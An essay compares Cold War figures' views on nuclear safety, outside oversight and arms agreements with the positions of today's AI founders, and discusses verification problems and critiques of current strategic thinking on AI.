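Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, was also the first chairman of the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety. Its members were so strict that frustrated colleagues called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". In 1950 it proposed a rule of thumb for the empty zone around a reactor:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(heat output in kilowatts)

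A large modern power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the rule would have required a zone with a 17-mile radius. Builders who wanted to work closer to towns had to offer another safeguard, and General Electric put one early reactor inside an enormous steel sphere.

Teller did not want to learn about reactors from disasters. In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, McCullough, Mills and Teller noted that there had been essentially no reactor accidents with serious consequences. Engineers therefore had little experience for estimating how likely one was. AI developers have the same difficulty estimating catastrophic risks.

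Yet Teller was much less cautious about the weapons he thought the country needed than he was about reactors. He opposed the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He told the Senate that it would damage American security, partly by hindering work on missile defence. He had also played down the danger of fallout from tests, comparing it to being an ounce overweight, and he promoted a plan to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions.

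Henry Kissinger is a better test of how belief in decline affects policy. His undergraduate thesis dealt at length with Oswald Spengler, the German writer who predicted the decline of the West. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the former head of the US Navy, reported that Kissinger told him in 1970 that the United States had passed its peak, like earlier civilisations, and that his job was to get the best possible deal from the Russians. Kissinger denied it. If Zumwalt was right, pessimism about the West led Kissinger to negotiate rather than pursue an arms race. Kissinger was a main architect of the first strategic arms limitation talks, which produced two agreements in 1972. In 2023, aged 100, he and the political scientist Graham Allison called for American and Chinese talks on limiting AI.

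Paul Nitze, who wrote NSC-68 and later sat on Team B, helped negotiate one of those agreements, the treaty limiting missile defences. He then campaigned against the next major treaty, in 1979, because he thought it left the Soviet Union with a dangerous advantage in missiles. In 1982, as Reagan's negotiator on missiles in Europe, he went beyond his instructions and worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods. Both governments rejected it. Nitze's view of Soviet aims changed much less than his view of particular agreements. He seems to have judged each agreement by whether it would leave American forces less vulnerable.

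Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) defined arms control as military cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Neither side had to trust or like the other. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued that forces able to survive an attack also protect against false alarms. A commander whose missiles would survive can wait to find out whether a warning is real, rather than having to decide within minutes, before the missiles are destroyed in their silos. Schelling therefore thought that some weapons made both sides safer, a position that was neither simply hawkish nor simply dovish.

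Iklé held a less common combination of views. He became head of the government's arms control agency in 1973, although the Hudson Institute recalls that he thought no agreement was sometimes better than the best one Moscow would accept. But he attacked proposals to launch American missiles as soon as radar showed an attack coming. The physicist Richard Garwin was a prominent supporter of arms control, but according to the National Security Archive (2019), he saw that policy as a way to strengthen deterrence. Iklé was a hawk, but on this question he worried more than Garwin about a false alarm.

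### Three separate attitudes

"Safety" can mean technical precautions, oversight by outsiders or agreements with a rival. The Cold War figures supported some of these and opposed others.

| Person | Technical safety | Outside oversight | Agreements with Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iklé | Wanted locks and two-person control | Little record | Preferred no treaty to a weak one |
| Teller | Strict on reactors, relaxed about fallout | Chaired a committee that checked other people's reactors | Opposed the 1963 test ban |
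| Kissinger | Little record | Kept Congress and his own negotiators in the dark | Helped design the 1972 limits |
| Nitze | Wanted forces that could survive an attack | Kept the NSC-68 draft from the defence secretary | Negotiated some limits and fought others |
| Schelling | Wanted forces that could wait out a false alarm | Little record | Saw limits as part of defence |

Lemnitzer warned Holifield's committee against moving too fast on the weapon locks it proposed, but at the same hearing he said he welcomed its visits and suggestions. He may only have been polite, but a general could accept oversight in principle and still resist a particular precaution.

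The three attitudes separate because fear of a rival does not affect them equally. It is a direct reason to oppose agreements, because the rival might cheat. It is a less direct reason to oppose oversight, which may cause delay or reveal secrets. It gives almost no reason to oppose precautions that take little time, and some reason to want them. The United States could lose an allied base after an accident there, and the Soviet Union could obtain a stolen bomb. By the same reasoning, an AI founder who fears China should be especially keen to stop anyone from stealing the company's models.

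Today's founders are just as hard to place on a single scale. Musk backed a law requiring outside audits, but his company has a poor record on testing. Amodei supports testing and disclosure laws but doubts that anyone could reach an enforceable agreement with Beijing. In 2023 Karp called for technical limits on what AI programs could connect to, but his current proposal for domestic restraint relies on the companies to restrain themselves. Thiel's warnings about a world government are a reason to expect him to oppose treaties, but they are weak evidence of whether he would want a lock on an autonomous weapon.

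### Defence intellectuals and founders compared

Iklé could only recommend putting locks on warheads. He needed the agreement of the Pentagon, engineers at Sandia, a congressional committee and eventually a president, and each had different reasons for agreeing. A founder with voting control could order or remove an equivalent safeguard in an afternoon. The slow process had the advantage that people who did not share Iklé's beliefs had to examine his proposal before anyone acted on it.

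Public money funded the weapons laboratories, so they did not have to win customers. Stevens recalls that funding for weapons research stayed roughly constant in real terms for decades. There was still pressure to hurry, because Sandia treated the delivery dates in the president's annual weapons plan as absolute. Today's AI companies rely mostly on private money, and there is far more of it. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts 2025 investment in AI infrastructure at $100 billion for Amazon, $85 billion for Google and $72 billion for Meta. Congress could question the $23 million for Kennedy's locks before approving it, whereas shareholders can question the AI companies' spending but mostly want to know when it will pay off.

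During the Cold War, several people could block a nuclear weapon on safety grounds. A 1960 directive required safety studies of every nuclear weapon system and presidential approval of its safety rules. Sandia also kept its safety assessors out of the departments that produced the weapons, so that they did not have to weigh safety against their colleagues' deadlines. These checks did not guarantee action, and 16 years passed between Fowler's letter and Cheney's ban. AI companies face fewer such checks. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety reports, but no official has to approve a model before its release. The companies usually make the decisions called for by their frontier safety policies themselves.

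Secrecy was worse during the Cold War in most ways. When a Sandia engineer tried to study past weapon accidents in the late 1950s, he found little data and no system for telling his colleagues about new accidents. AI companies publish long reports on their models, and their employees talk to journalists. However, the law can eventually make government secrets public. The National Security Archive requested Stevens's history under the Freedom of Information Act in 2014 and published it in 2022. The Act does not cover private companies' records, so historians may depend on lawsuits and leaks to learn what AI executives knew.

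If Cold War strategists were wrong, they would die with everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND, recalled that he and some colleagues did not join its generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect. AI founders also share the risk of a catastrophe, but they stand to make enormous fortunes if a gamble succeeds, while people who own no shares and never agreed to the gamble bear most of the danger. RAND's analysts could gain influence and good jobs from an alarming forecast, but not fortunes of that size.

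Verification limited what Cold War rivals could agree on. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two sides could not settle how many inspections to allow. Washington had asked for seven a year and Moscow had offered three. The 1972 agreement on offensive missiles limited launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count, and both sides then added more.

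An AI agreement could fail in the same way. Governments might be able to count large data centres, but companies could respond by getting more out of each one. Karp says he would accept heavy constraints if he knew that America's rivals would not build military AI. Kennedy and Nixon had no such certainty, so they signed agreements on what they could check and kept competing on the rest.

### Where the parallel fails

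Coded locks did not reduce a bomb's explosive power, and Wiesner could tell Kennedy that they would not make the weapons less reliable. With AI, however, customers often pay for the same behaviour that needs controlling. An agent that can find and repair flaws in software can also find flaws to exploit, so a safeguard against misuse may make the product less useful.

Nuclear weapons also spent almost all their time in storage or on alert, and every day without using one was a success. An AI company earns money only when people use its models, and it learns how to improve them partly from that use. Everyone at Lemnitzer's hearing agreed that an accidental nuclear explosion would be a disaster, though they disagreed about how to prevent it. The AI industry does not yet have that kind of agreement about the danger it faces, since Andreessen denies that AI could decide to kill people at all.

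These differences mostly make restraint harder for AI companies than it was for the Pentagon. But companies can test their models millions of times, while the Pentagon could not rehearse a nuclear war. A safeguard also pays for itself if it opens new markets. Similarly, the military eventually came to value the locks on its weapons partly because they made it safer to spread the weapons out in a crisis.

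### Is strategic thinking about AI thinner?

Wright (2026) argues in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* that the atomic age produced creative and sometimes enlightened thinking about security, while the AI age has had roughly the opposite effect. The "Blob" is his name for the American foreign-policy establishment. He describes a podcast in which two former Biden administration officials discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. They mentioned international norms briefly and doubtfully, but did not mention a treaty or any other agreement. Both wanted the United States to keep its lead.

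Wright uses game theory to object that China and the United States each have a selfish reason to cooperate, because both could lose if hackers stole such a model or if one country mistook a computer failure for an attack. He adds that a growing American lead could tempt China to attack before it fell too far behind. As an example of better thinking, he cites the 1972 treaty on missile defence, in which Nixon accepted that American missiles would stay vulnerable as long as Soviet ones did too. Kissinger, a reputed pessimist, and Nitze, a lifelong alarmist, both worked on that treaty.

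Wright understates how much strategic thinking about AI exists. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, surveys RAND studies of an AGI race, forecasts in which a small lead becomes decisive, and proposals for a new system of deterrence. It compares the present to the first years of the Cold War, before decades of work, new disciplines and a good deal of luck led to an understanding of the new weapons. On that comparison, Wright is judging a young field against a mature one. *Strategy and Arms Control* appeared 16 years after Hiroshima, and Nixon signed the missile-defence treaty 11 years after that.

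Pruet and colleagues also argue that governments need better technical information from AI laboratories, as they once needed it from nuclear scientists. That is true, but most of the nuclear scientists worked for the government. OpenAI would be giving facts about its own products to the people deciding whether to restrict those products.

CSIS's essay is another response to Wright. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat and that the United States should adopt a strategy of restraint abroad, but it also favours lighter regulation of technology companies and faster AI development at home. Wright also criticises the race with China but wants restraint in building AI, so the two disagree about oversight.

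Wright's evidence that officials are not thinking hard enough comes from a few public conversations, and officials may say more in private. He also judges the atomic age generously. Iklé, who was there, complained that its theorists had invented enough concepts of deterrence "to fill a library", although deterrence cannot stop a madman or prevent an accident like the one at Goldsboro.
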